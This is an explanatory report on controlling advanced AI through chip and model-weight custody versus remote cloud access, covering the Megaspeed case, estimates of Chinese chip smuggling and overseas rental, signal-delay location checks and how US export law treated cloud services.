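# Controlling AI chips and model files versus controlling remote access to what they can do

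## What custody controls protect and what remote service changes

Governments and companies safeguard advanced artificial intelligence (AI) through custody controls and service controls. Custody controls restrict who may hold a physical object or a file, and where. Examples include export licences for AI chips and the guarded storage in which a developer keeps its models. Service controls restrict who may use a capability over a network, for what purpose, and how much. For example, a cloud company may check a customer's identity before renting out its computers.

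Service controls exist because people can use a chip, computer or model over a network without possessing it. This is called remote access, and it is how most people use AI. Someone in Nairobi who types a question into a chatbot may be using a model running on chips in Iowa.

### From chip to agent

An AI capability reaches its user through several layers, and different people hold and use each one.

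Developers train and run their models on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), in data centres, which are large buildings full of networked servers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. A few firms, such as Google and Meta, own clusters of this size, but most developers rent them from cloud companies.

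The basic form of rental is infrastructure as a service (IaaS). *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), the US government's standard definition, describes IaaS as a service in which the customer gets processing power, storage and networking and may run any software on them, including the operating system, while the provider keeps and manages the hardware. Two other forms give the customer less to manage. With platform as a service, the provider also runs the operating system and supplies programming tools. With software as a service, the customer uses a finished application. The chips may be the same in all three cases, and a company can train a model on either a managed platform or a bare rented machine, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) notes in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief on a bill in the US Congress.

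AI chips run a model's weights, the huge set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as parameters for the strength of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. Custody of the weights matters because they are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips to load it onto can run the model. Running one copy takes far less computing power than training did. The developer normally controls the weights but often keeps them on a cloud company's machines, so both firms have to guard them. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone may download the resulting open-weight models.

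Developers who keep their weights private usually sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model that the developer runs. The developer's servers run each request, such as a piece of text, through the model and send back an answer, while the weights stay on the servers. The customer may well be another company with its own app, in which case the developer doesn't know the person who finally reads the answer.

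An agent is a model running in a loop with tools. A program around the model reads its output, carries out the action it calls for (running code, opening a web page, making a payment), feeds the result back in, and repeats until the task ends. Bengio and colleagues define agents as doing this with little or no human oversight. The loop can run on a laptop while the model runs in a data centre on another continent. Some agents rent computing power themselves, so the customer is a program.

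Companies in other countries can use chips that only a data centre's owner holds. For example, a start-up in one country might rent chips in a second, load its model onto them, and sell API access to a firm in a third, whose agents place orders on websites in a fourth.

### Three things to keep in place

Governments have taken export rules on chips further in practice than any other hardware control, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). In October 2022 the United States banned selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI, and it updated the restrictions a year later. The concern was largely military. Sastry and colleagues describe such rules as attempts to slow technological development by geopolitical rivals, especially their armed forces. These rules depend on the chips staying where the exporter said they would go.

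*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reviews ways to verify chip exports. An inspector can visit the data centre and compare serial numbers with export records. This works fairly well, but it is expensive, and people can stage it. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used dummy servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for machines that had already left. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

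A cheaper check relies on signal delay. Each advanced AI chip contains a unique cryptographic key, so it can prove its identity when a server at a known place sends it a message. No signal travels faster than light, so the time *t* between message and reply limits the chip's distance from the server to *d* ≤ *vt*/2, where *v* is the speed of the signal. In optical fibre, *v* is about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds places the chip within roughly 1,000 kilometres of the server. An operator can make the estimate less precise by routing traffic over a longer path. The check also can't locate a chip in a shipping crate, because only an installed and networked chip can reply.

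Model weights are harder to keep in custody than chips because a thief can copy them and leave the original file in place. An inventory will not reveal the loss, though the developer can log which accounts open the file and how much data leaves the building. A thief with the weights can run the model on other machines, beyond the developer's usage rules and monitoring, and can pass copies on. Sastry and colleagues rate trained models low on how easily anyone can detect or quantify them, and medium on how easily a holder can exclude other people from them. They rate chips high on all three.

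The air gap is the oldest of these ideas and applies to whole systems. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, defines it as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and no automated logical one, so data crosses only by hand, as when a person carries a disk from one computer to another. An air gap keeps outsiders from getting in over a network and keeps secret data, or a model, from leaving the same way. The people who maintain it watch for cables, radio links and people with disks. Commercial usage is looser. TechTarget's *air gapping* also lists "logical" air gaps, in which encryption and access rules separate machines on the same network. These do not meet Shirey's definition, because the machines still have a physical connection.

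| Control | What the person applying it can observe | What stays out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inspection | Serial numbers, the number of machines, whether they work | Who uses the chips over a network; anything after the inspector leaves |
| Signal-delay check | Which chip replies, and how far away it can be at most | The user and the work; chips in transit or switched off |
| Weight storage | Which accounts open the file; how much data leaves the store | Copies elsewhere; what customers do with the model's answers |
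| Air gap | Cables, radio links, disks going in and out | What authorised people inside do with the system |

### Why regulators like objects

Officials can count, inspect, and seize chips, and stop them at a border. These things are hard to do with an idea or published code. Sastry and colleagues mention the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Once a method is public, anyone can copy it with almost no effort, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies.

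Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make computing hardware different. It is detectable, because a large AI data centre covers the area of several football fields and needs power and permits for a site of that size. It is excludable, because whoever has a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. It is quantifiable, because chips can be counted and their speed measured, so a regulator can set a threshold for either. The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain. When they wrote, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced. A government that can influence two or three firms can therefore influence nearly the whole supply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that this leverage would shrink if other suppliers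 caught up.

Hardware is also rivalrous, meaning that while one person's job uses a chip's full capacity, nobody else can use that chip. So a government that denies a buyer 10,000 chips denies them a definite amount of computing, unless they can get it some other way.

In explaining excludability, Sastry and colleagues note that anyone who wants to use AI chips must either possess them or rent access from someone who does. They also concede that finding a data centre does not reveal which models run inside it. For that, the owner would have to monitor and report what customers do.

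### What remote use changes

Mell and Grance's definition of cloud computing includes several features that matter for custody. Providers pool their hardware to serve many customers, and their software reassigns capacity as demand shifts, so a chip that trains a weather model on Monday can train something else on Tuesday without being moved. Customers can connect from any ordinary device, wherever they are, and generally do not know exactly where the machines are. They can order capacity without human contact and scale up quickly.

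A chip exporter, by contrast, deals with a buyer, a shipment and a destination, and each leaves paperwork. In a rental, the chip may already be in the country its export licence allows. The customer sends code and data to it and receives results, so customs officers have no shipment to inspect. The chip would pass every location check in the table above throughout the rental. Chinese companies have rented American chips in other countries' data centres this way.

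The provider still holds the chip, though, and can refuse access to it. An exporter who regrets a sale has to get the hardware back, whereas a cloud company only has to close the account. Whether it does so depends on what it knows about the customer and what the law or its own policy requires.

### The four questions

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that cloud companies act as intermediaries for AI regulators, much as banks do under money-laundering law. The companies would serve as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. Securing is largely custody work, such as protecting a customer's weights from thieves. The other three roles depend on who the user is, what their purpose is, how much they are using, and whether the provider can withdraw access. An export inspector with a list of serial numbers does not have to answer any of these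 questions.

The usual way to identify customers is a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which requires a provider to establish a client's identity before serving them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) traces the practice to the fight against money laundering and terrorist financing. For computing, Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters collect a high-risk customer's registration, owners, directors and intended use, and screen the names against sanctions and export lists. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, lists the obvious ways around such checks, which are shell companies that hide the real owner and virtual private networks that mask where a connection comes from. How hard it is to identify customers also depends on the layer of service. *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that a customer who trains a large model typically commits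 to a long job and is easy to identify, while a company selling API access receives large numbers of small requests, many of them from other programs.

A customer's purpose is harder to establish. A provider can check whether what a customer declares fits its business, and ask, for example, why a small biology laboratory wants so much computing power. Heim and colleagues think that billing records and basic technical data, which providers mostly have already, are probably enough to tell a large training run from ordinary use of a finished model. These records and data are not enough to show what data went into the training, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. To learn that, the provider would need to look at the customer's code and data. Tan reports that cloud companies generally say they do not monitor workloads, partly for privacy, though they are technically able to.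 An API provider, by contrast, runs the model itself, so its servers process the content of every request.

Quantity is the most tractable of the four, because providers meter their services anyway. Avellar and Grunewald give the sum for an audit:

total operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

If 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, run at 40% of that peak for 30 days, they perform about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is a hundredth of 10<sup>26</sup>, the level at which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a training run. But this calculation covers only one provider. If a customer splits the work equally among five providers, each sees only a fifth of the total, which is why Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as banks do to catch fraud.

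A provider that still runs the service can withdraw access quickly, but this only ends future use. A customer who has finished training on rented chips can keep the weights, and an API customer keeps every answer already received. If someone has downloaded an open-weight model onto their own computer, there is no account to close. Heim and colleagues add that, unless other countries adopt similar rules, a customer whom one provider turns away can take the work to a jurisdiction with less oversight.

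## Chinese companies renting American chips in other countries' data centres

According to King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, as of May 2026 the US prohibited sales of Nvidia's best AI chips, the Blackwell generation, to Chinese customers. It licensed sales of the older H200, reportedly with a cap of 75,000 chips per customer. No cap applied to chips that a Chinese company used over a network, so a company outside China could buy Blackwells, install them in Malaysia, and sell computing time on them to a customer in Hangzhou.

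When a Chinese company rents chips abroad, the chips stay in the country declared on their export papers. In smuggling, which was always illegal, someone declares a shipment for Malaysia, for example, and then moves the chips on to China. News reports often confuse the two, partly because the same companies are involved in both. Rental was generally legal if neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, according to Grunewald (2026) in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*. In November 2026 the US introduced a licence requirement for large rentals, as Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

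### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips. According to Tom's Hardware, a Chinese gaming business spun it off. Between 2023 and November 2025 it reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, which made it Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed put servers in data centres in the region and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Nvidia publicly endorsed Megaspeed by making it an official Cloud Partner.

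Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), citing Bloomberg, reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed of moving chips into China without a licence. They also suspect that it is a Chinese company in practice, wherever it is registered. If it is, the sales to it broke US rules even if every chip is still in Malaysia.

There is a fair amount of evidence about ownership, but none of it is conclusive. *Covert Compute* (2026), a study by the non-profit C4ADS based on corporate and trade records, found a network of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. According to press reports collected by Grunewald, Alibaba lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, and New York Times reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025 found two employees and heard that most of the directors were based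 in China.

The evidence for smuggling is weaker. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it hasn't said how many were there. Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they held no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia also did the count itself and had an interest in the result. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

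Nvidia's statements about when it cut Megaspeed off are also hard to reconcile. The company says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, but that November it told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off, and that the answer was no. Bloomberg also found in Malaysian trade records that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, that same month, as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. The imports do not prove that Nvidia broke its ban, because Megaspeed also bought from a server maker called Aivres.

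The US investigation of Megaspeed began in 2024, and officials made an in-person check in Singapore with local law enforcement in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The Justice Department now leads it as a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Singapore's police have confirmed that they are also investigating "suspected breaches of our domestic laws", according to Cryptorank's *Nvidia client Megaspeed investigated in Singapore for export violations*.

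*Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, cites three people familiar with the matter. It reports that Chinese AI companies expected Washington to respond to the Megaspeed case, and that some tried to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad before it did.

### Rentals in other places

Megaspeed was unusually large, but the arrangement was common. TechSpot describes Alibaba and ByteDance moving training to Southeast Asian clusters with chips from the H100 and A100 families. A data-centre executive in Singapore called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted to use the best hardware and stay within the rules. In Japan, Tencent has used Blackwell chips through a local company, Datasection.

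According to a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report, Aivres sold 32 racks of Blackwell chips to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million. Each rack holds 72 chips, so the sale came to about 2,300. Indosat installed them in Jakarta for a customer, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech, to use. An inspector in Jakarta would have found all the chips in place, held by an Indonesian company with Indonesian paperwork.

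A customer can use chips abroad without a fast connection. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, trained models on Nvidia chips there, and planned to take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2025). *No Red Flags*, a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), points out that Chinese companies could also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

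A few cases combine rental with smuggling. Chinese financing filings describe Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, as renting banned Nvidia servers inside China. Grunewald reports that the servers belong to a drone distributor, which got them through a subsidiary of an online alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes the filings. If the filings are right, the chips entered China unlawfully, and a location check could have detected them.

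### How many chips

Researchers compare different chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an Nvidia H100. A B200 counts as about 2.5. The measure leaves out memory, which matters a lot for running trained models.

The most detailed estimate of chip smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). A smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and then be sold in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total both from diversions and from sales.

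It made one estimate from the supply end, starting with the cases in indictments and press investigations, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted these for allegations that may be false, then scaled up for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. Its central guess is that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It made a second estimate from the buyers' end, using journalists' interviews to multiply the number of Chinese dealers by the chips each one sells. With an allowance for chips that never pass through a dealer, this gave about 700,000. A weighted combination of the two estimates has a median of 660,000.

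The two ends overlap, which is reassuring. But two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of the listed total, and the Megaspeed entry consists of the 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's first audit. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of those chips reached China.

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz interprets the gap as a sign that about $3 billion of chips were smuggled.

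Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is enough power to run about 1.2 million H100s, going by the figure Sastry and colleagues give for a cluster of them. SemiAnalysis tracks the supply chain and has consistently counted more chips leaving the factories than it can find in data centres outside China. The public part of its evidence is customs data. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears in China's figures as an import from Taiwan but not in Taiwan's as an export to China. The value of servers China reports receiving from Taiwan is 75 times more than Taiwan reports sending.

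Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary servers would also produce a gap, but they infer from the price that these servers contain AI chips. Servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian data average $350,000 to $450,000 each, and only AI servers cost that much. On this basis they find at least $11 billion of trade in 2026. Some of the expensive servers that reached China this year were legal, because the US has allowed H200 sales since December 2025. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have arrived. With eight chips per server and a price of $400,000 per server, they would account for about $2 billion, which leaves most of the gap unexplained.

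None of these figures includes rented chips, which are harder to estimate because rentals don't appear in customs data. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* started with the clusters that Chinese companies are known to use abroad, gave each a range of possible sizes, and added a multiplier to account for undiscovered clusters. The largest uncertainty came from a ByteDance cluster run with Oracle in Johor, in southern Malaysia. A simulation that repeatedly drew values from these ranges gave a median of about 1.03 million H100-equivalents.

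King estimated lower and upper bounds on how much computing capacity Chinese companies rent abroad. For the lower bound, she added up the rentals that journalists have reported. For the upper bound, she started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 and removed chips that went to China or to companies with no cloud business, which left 16 million. Removing the capacity that American frontier labs use left 11 million, and further subtractions left 9 million. This upper bound on Chinese use is very loose because it includes all the capacity that anyone could rent. King thinks actual Chinese use is probably near her lower bound.

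| Estimate | Smuggled into China (H100-equivalents) | Rented abroad (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 1.03 million (600,000 to 1.8 million) |
| Epoch AI, to the end of 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | – |
| King, May 2026 | – | 670,000 to 9 million |
| Nanos and colleagues, December 2026 | more than 1.5 gigawatts of chips | – |

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that Chinese AI companies get about 24% of their computing power from chips rented abroad and about 22% from smuggled chips, as Jeong (2026) reports for the Korean news site iNews24. On the trend before the November rule, it expected rented capacity to grow from 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. If these estimates are roughly right, stopping all smuggling would have left Chinese companies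 with the larger of the two sources, rented chips.

### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification is the main technical proposal against smuggling. It uses the signal delay described in the previous section, and it works like this:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware and sends the result back.
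3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against its record for that chip. Because the number is new each time, nobody can record an answer in advance.
4. The server turns the time into a maximum distance. At 200 kilometres per millisecond, a round trip of 2 milliseconds puts the chip at most 200 kilometres away.

Slow routers and indirect cable routes can only delay a chip's reply, so they can make the chip look farther away than it is but never nearer. To make a distant chip appear nearby, a smuggler would have to extract its secret key and put it in another machine close to the server.

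Suppose a company in Johor owns a chip and a trusted server in Singapore checks its location. The cable between them is 60 kilometres long, so the signal spends 0.6 milliseconds in the fibre on the round trip. Network equipment and signing the reply add another 1.4. The total of 2 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 200 kilometres of Singapore. That area includes Johor but also some Indonesian territory, so the check would need more servers to establish which country the chip is in. It does rule out China. A reply from Hangzhou, for example, which is about 3,650 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 36 milliseconds.

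The chip is in Johor, so it correctly passes the location check. Meanwhile, an engineer in Hangzhou logs in, uploads her code and starts a training run on it. Her signal takes longer to reach the chip than the signal from the checking server in Singapore. The blogger kdwalmsley, in *"Experts" wrong again*, gives a round trip of 32.7 milliseconds between Singapore and Shantou, a port on China's south coast, and Hangzhou is farther north. But the server times only its own exchange with the chip, so it would get the same reply if the engineer were in Kuala Lumpur or if nobody were using the chip.

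The delay between a user and a distant data centre matters little for large training runs, because the chips constantly exchange data with each other inside the building, while the engineer only has to start the job and check on it. ChinaTalk nonetheless cites this delay as a reason to doubt that Chinese companies can use distant chips for such runs.

 A reader's comment under the article names a likelier obstacle, China's restrictions on sending its users' data overseas.

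The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require controlled chips to carry a location-verification mechanism within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Exporters would also have to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, if they learned that a chip was somewhere it shouldn't be. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of 2025.

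Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built its own location software, which estimates what country a chip is in from how long the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Data-centre owners choose whether to install it, and a smuggler presumably would not. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that Nvidia was stepping up its chip tracking in Southeast Asia.

### The case for checking location anyway

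Location checks would still be very useful against smuggling, which may supply a fifth of China's AI computing power. Nvidia had to visit warehouses to look for Megaspeed's chips, and outsiders still can't tell how many it found. If the chips had been installed and able to respond to a trusted server, US officials could have counted them without relying on Nvidia's word. An inspector could then have started with the chips that didn't respond.

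Governments in the region have had the same trouble. In March 2025 Singapore's minister K. Shanmugam could not say whether servers sent from Singapore to Malaysia had stayed there: "we do not know for certain at this point" (Fortune, 2025). The US asked Malaysia that month to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to another Fortune report (2025). Checking every shipment in person would be a lot of work for officials. The US had eight export control officers abroad in 2025 and plans to have 20 by the end of 2026, Jeong reports.

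Some smuggling can be detected without new technology. Grunewald describes a Bangkok firm, OBON, that reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Super Micro case. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity in a country with a few hundred megawatts in total, so a seller could have asked where they would be installed.

A rented chip in Johor is also preferable to a smuggled one in Shenzhen because someone outside China can switch it off. Nvidia has some influence over cloud companies too, because they want its next generation of chips. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that in November 2026 Nvidia told overseas cloud partners that at least 51% of their business must come from outside China. One provider said this would "definitely hurt business", according to Udinmwen (2026) in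 *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. But a quota like this only works if the provider knows which customers are Chinese and reports them honestly, and a location check can't help with either.

### The case for allowing rental

The simplest argument for allowing rental is that it brings in money. Megaspeed alone accounted for $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, and data-centre companies in several friendly countries built their businesses on Chinese tenants. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary (2026). Other customers will rent some of that capacity, so the final loss may be smaller.

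Supporters can also argue that rental keeps Chinese AI development visible to others, because a cloud company has a contract, payment records and usage data, and nobody outside China has these for a smuggled server. But a government gets this visibility only if providers have to report, and so far the advantage has been mostly theoretical. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies, and none would say. King knows of no provider that gives the figure to the US government. In August 2026, a US agency was still working out how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

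The argument about dependence is the hardest to settle. A Chinese lab that rents Nvidia chips has less reason to adapt its software to Huawei's, and it keeps its access only as long as its supplier permits. The dependence appears to be real. Jeong reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to more than a year without overseas computing power. A supporter of rental could argue that this dependence provides leverage worth keeping. An opponent could reply that rented American chips are roughly doubling the pace of a leading Chinese lab, and that the lab would keep every model it finished before its access was cut off.

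If the US closes off rental, some of the demand will move to Chinese chips and some to smugglers. Location checks would then matter more, because smuggling would be the main remaining way to get the best American chips. According to Downing, the black-market price of a rack of B300 chips had already reached $2.8 million in early November 2026, before the new rule came out.

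## Why US export law did not count renting a computer as an export

Chinese companies could legally rent chips in Malaysia because US export law regulates what happens to an item, and a rented chip stays where it is. The main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), covers commodities, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. It lets the president control their export, reexport and in-country transfer, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). An export sends an item out of the United States, a reexport sends it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its end use or end user within a foreign country. The president has delegated these powers to BIS, which exercises them through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

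BIS keeps its authority over an item wherever the item goes. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the EAR cover everything in the United States, American-made items anywhere, and foreign-made items with enough American content or a close enough link to American technology. An Nvidia chip made in Taiwan and installed in Johor is normally subject to the EAR, so its owner needs a licence to send it to Shanghai.

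In 2026 BIS confirmed that an advanced chip needs a licence in any country if the company receiving it, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China (Holland & Knight, 2026). A Shanghai company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur therefore couldn't take delivery of Nvidia's best chips without a licence, but it could rent them from a Malaysian company.

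### What BIS decided about the cloud

In October 2008 BIS received a letter about whether the EAR applied to companies that had begun selling computing capacity over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied in January with an advisory opinion, a letter interpreting the rules for a particular set of facts. It concluded that the service was not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

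A provider that sent a customer controlled software, or a technical manual that wasn't public, would still be exporting it. But the rental itself was outside the EAR, so the provider did not have to ask what country the customer came from.

BIS also considered who exports the results. Suppose a customer abroad uses a rented computer in Virginia to design a controlled machine part, then downloads the drawings. Because the customer gets the main benefit, BIS decided that the provider is not the exporter unless it acts as the customer's agent. The customer can't be the exporter either, because the EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States. BIS did not say who the exporter would then be. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) called the reasoning "a bit at odds" with the usual way of thinking about exports.

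The EAR already contained one restriction on remote use. A licence exception called APP let companies ship certain computers abroad without an individual licence, on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or over a network. BIS kept this condition for single machines whose users could be identified. It dropped the condition for clouds that moved work among many machines, because nobody could tell which machine a given person had used. This objection is weaker for AI training today, since a customer who trains a large model usually reserves a particular cluster for weeks or months.

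In a 2011 opinion, BIS decided that a cloud provider doesn't need export licences for foreign IT staff who can see controlled data on its servers, according to Latham & Watkins. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS applied the 2009 reasoning to software that customers use on the provider's server and never download. The foreign customer sends in data and gets processed data back, so "there is no export of software". This applied even to foreign government users of encryption software who might have needed a licence to download it.

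BIS's 2014 reasoning also applies to a chatbot, because the weights stay on the developer's server. BIS did not have AI models in mind at the time.

### The premise that carries the weight

The argument in these opinions has three premises and a conclusion:

1. BIS may regulate the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items.
2. For any of these to happen, someone has to send or hand over an item to somebody else.
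3. A company that rents out computing capacity keeps the hardware and sends the customer no item.
4. So renting out computing capacity is not an export, reexport or transfer, and needs no licence from BIS.

The hardware stays with the provider, but the argument that renting it out is not an export also depends on the premise that an export requires someone to send or hand over an item. BIS had some choice about that premise.

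BIS treats technology differently, in that giving someone access to it can count as an export. If a company shows controlled source code to a foreign engineer in the United States, it has made a "deemed export". Under a 2016 rule that Latham & Watkins describes, a company can store properly encrypted technical data on a foreign server without exporting it, as long as the server isn't in a D:5 country. The export happens when the company gives someone abroad the password or decryption key.

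The reason for the difference is that an engineer who reads a blueprint can take away what she learned, while someone who uses a chip leaves the chip behind. But a customer who trains a model on rented chips takes away the weights, which may be why the government wanted to restrict the chips.

The definition of an in-country transfer is also a problem for the argument, because it includes a change of end user and so may not require the item to move. If a Malaysian company buys chips for its own research and later rents the whole cluster to a company in Shanghai, the cluster arguably has a new end user. BIS did not discuss this in its 2009 opinion, but relied on it in 2025.

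A more basic objection is that customers care about what an item does for them. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gives the example of someone abroad running Adobe Photoshop on an American server. Apart from a slight lag, the program works just as it would on the user's own hard drive. The post calls BIS's approach a "literalist view of software exports".

The literalist view had advantages, though. If every use of hosted software could be an export, an American company selling accounting software online might have to check every foreign customer against export rules. Latham & Watkins credits the 2014 opinion with allowing the online software industry to grow without this burden. BIS also wrote its first opinion before anyone was renting tens of thousands of chips to train a language model.

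Whether BIS could reverse its position on its own is disputed. The opinions interpret regulations and are older than ECRA. If the limit came only from BIS's reading of its own rules, BIS could have removed it by writing new ones. Senator Dave McCormick, who sponsored a bill on remote access, argued that the limit was in the statute and that BIS had "no authority to require a license" when someone trains a model on chips remotely. If he is right, only Congress could remove the limit.

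### Laws that control services directly

Other US laws restrict services whether or not an item has moved. Even the EAR have one such rule, section 744.6, which restricts what "US persons" may do. BIS confirmed in its 2009 opinion that this rule applied to cloud companies. A provider needed a licence for any service that it knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. Being aware of a high probability that a service would do so counted as knowing. But providers had no duty to ask who their customers were, and the company behind the 2008 letter had told BIS that providers couldn't see what customers ran. Providers would therefore seldom have known enough for the rule to apply.

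The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the arms-export rules administered by the State Department, go further. They require Americans to get approval to provide a "defense service". This includes helping a foreign person design, build, repair or use a defence article such as a missile or a fighter jet, whether the help takes place in the United States or abroad. An American engineer who advises a foreign air force on repairing its jets provides a defence service even if she brings no parts or documents.

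To use this approach for computing, the government could classify advanced AI chips as defence articles. A cloud company whose engineers helped a Shanghai customer set up a training run would then need approval, and would almost certainly not get it, because US policy is to refuse such approvals for China. A customer who rents chips through a website without human help is a harder case, because the provider may not have given anything that counts as assistance. Morgan Lewis (2012) pointed out that none of ITAR, the EAR and the sanctions regulations defined cloud computing. The classification would also heavily burden ordinary business, because a German carmaker that asked an American cloud company for help with its chips would be asking for a defence service.

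Sanctions depend on who the customer is. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs them, and when OFAC blocks a company, Americans generally may not do any business with that company. Some sanctions cover a whole country and ban services as well as goods, with exceptions. BIS warned in its 2009 opinion that a provider might need an OFAC licence to serve certain places or people, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) gave cloud companies similar advice.

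If OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, blocked a Shanghai AI company, American cloud companies could not rent chips to it, whether or not the rental counted as an export. The ban would not bind a Malaysian cloud company in the same way, because it is not American. The Treasury can put pressure on foreign companies by threatening to sanction them too, and many of them depend on payments in dollars. But blocking a company affects much more than its computing. Blocking Alibaba, for example, would also disrupt its ordinary trade with American shops and banks. Sanctions are therefore a poor way to restrict one activity of a large company, though they would work better against a small firm that exists mainly to obtain chips.

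### Three attempts before November 2026

BIS first tried to find out who was renting computers. In *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), it proposed that American IaaS providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and require their foreign resellers to do the same. Providers would also have to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with malicious hacking. In the worst cases, the Commerce Secretary could restrict or forbid accounts for a particular foreign person, or for customers in a country where many people abused American cloud services.

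The proposal relied on the president's emergency economic powers, which also underlie most sanctions, so BIS didn't have to show that anything had been exported. Most of the proposal came from a 2021 executive order on hackers who rented American servers, attacked their targets and moved on before investigators could identify them. Its AI reporting requirement came from a second order, in October 2023.

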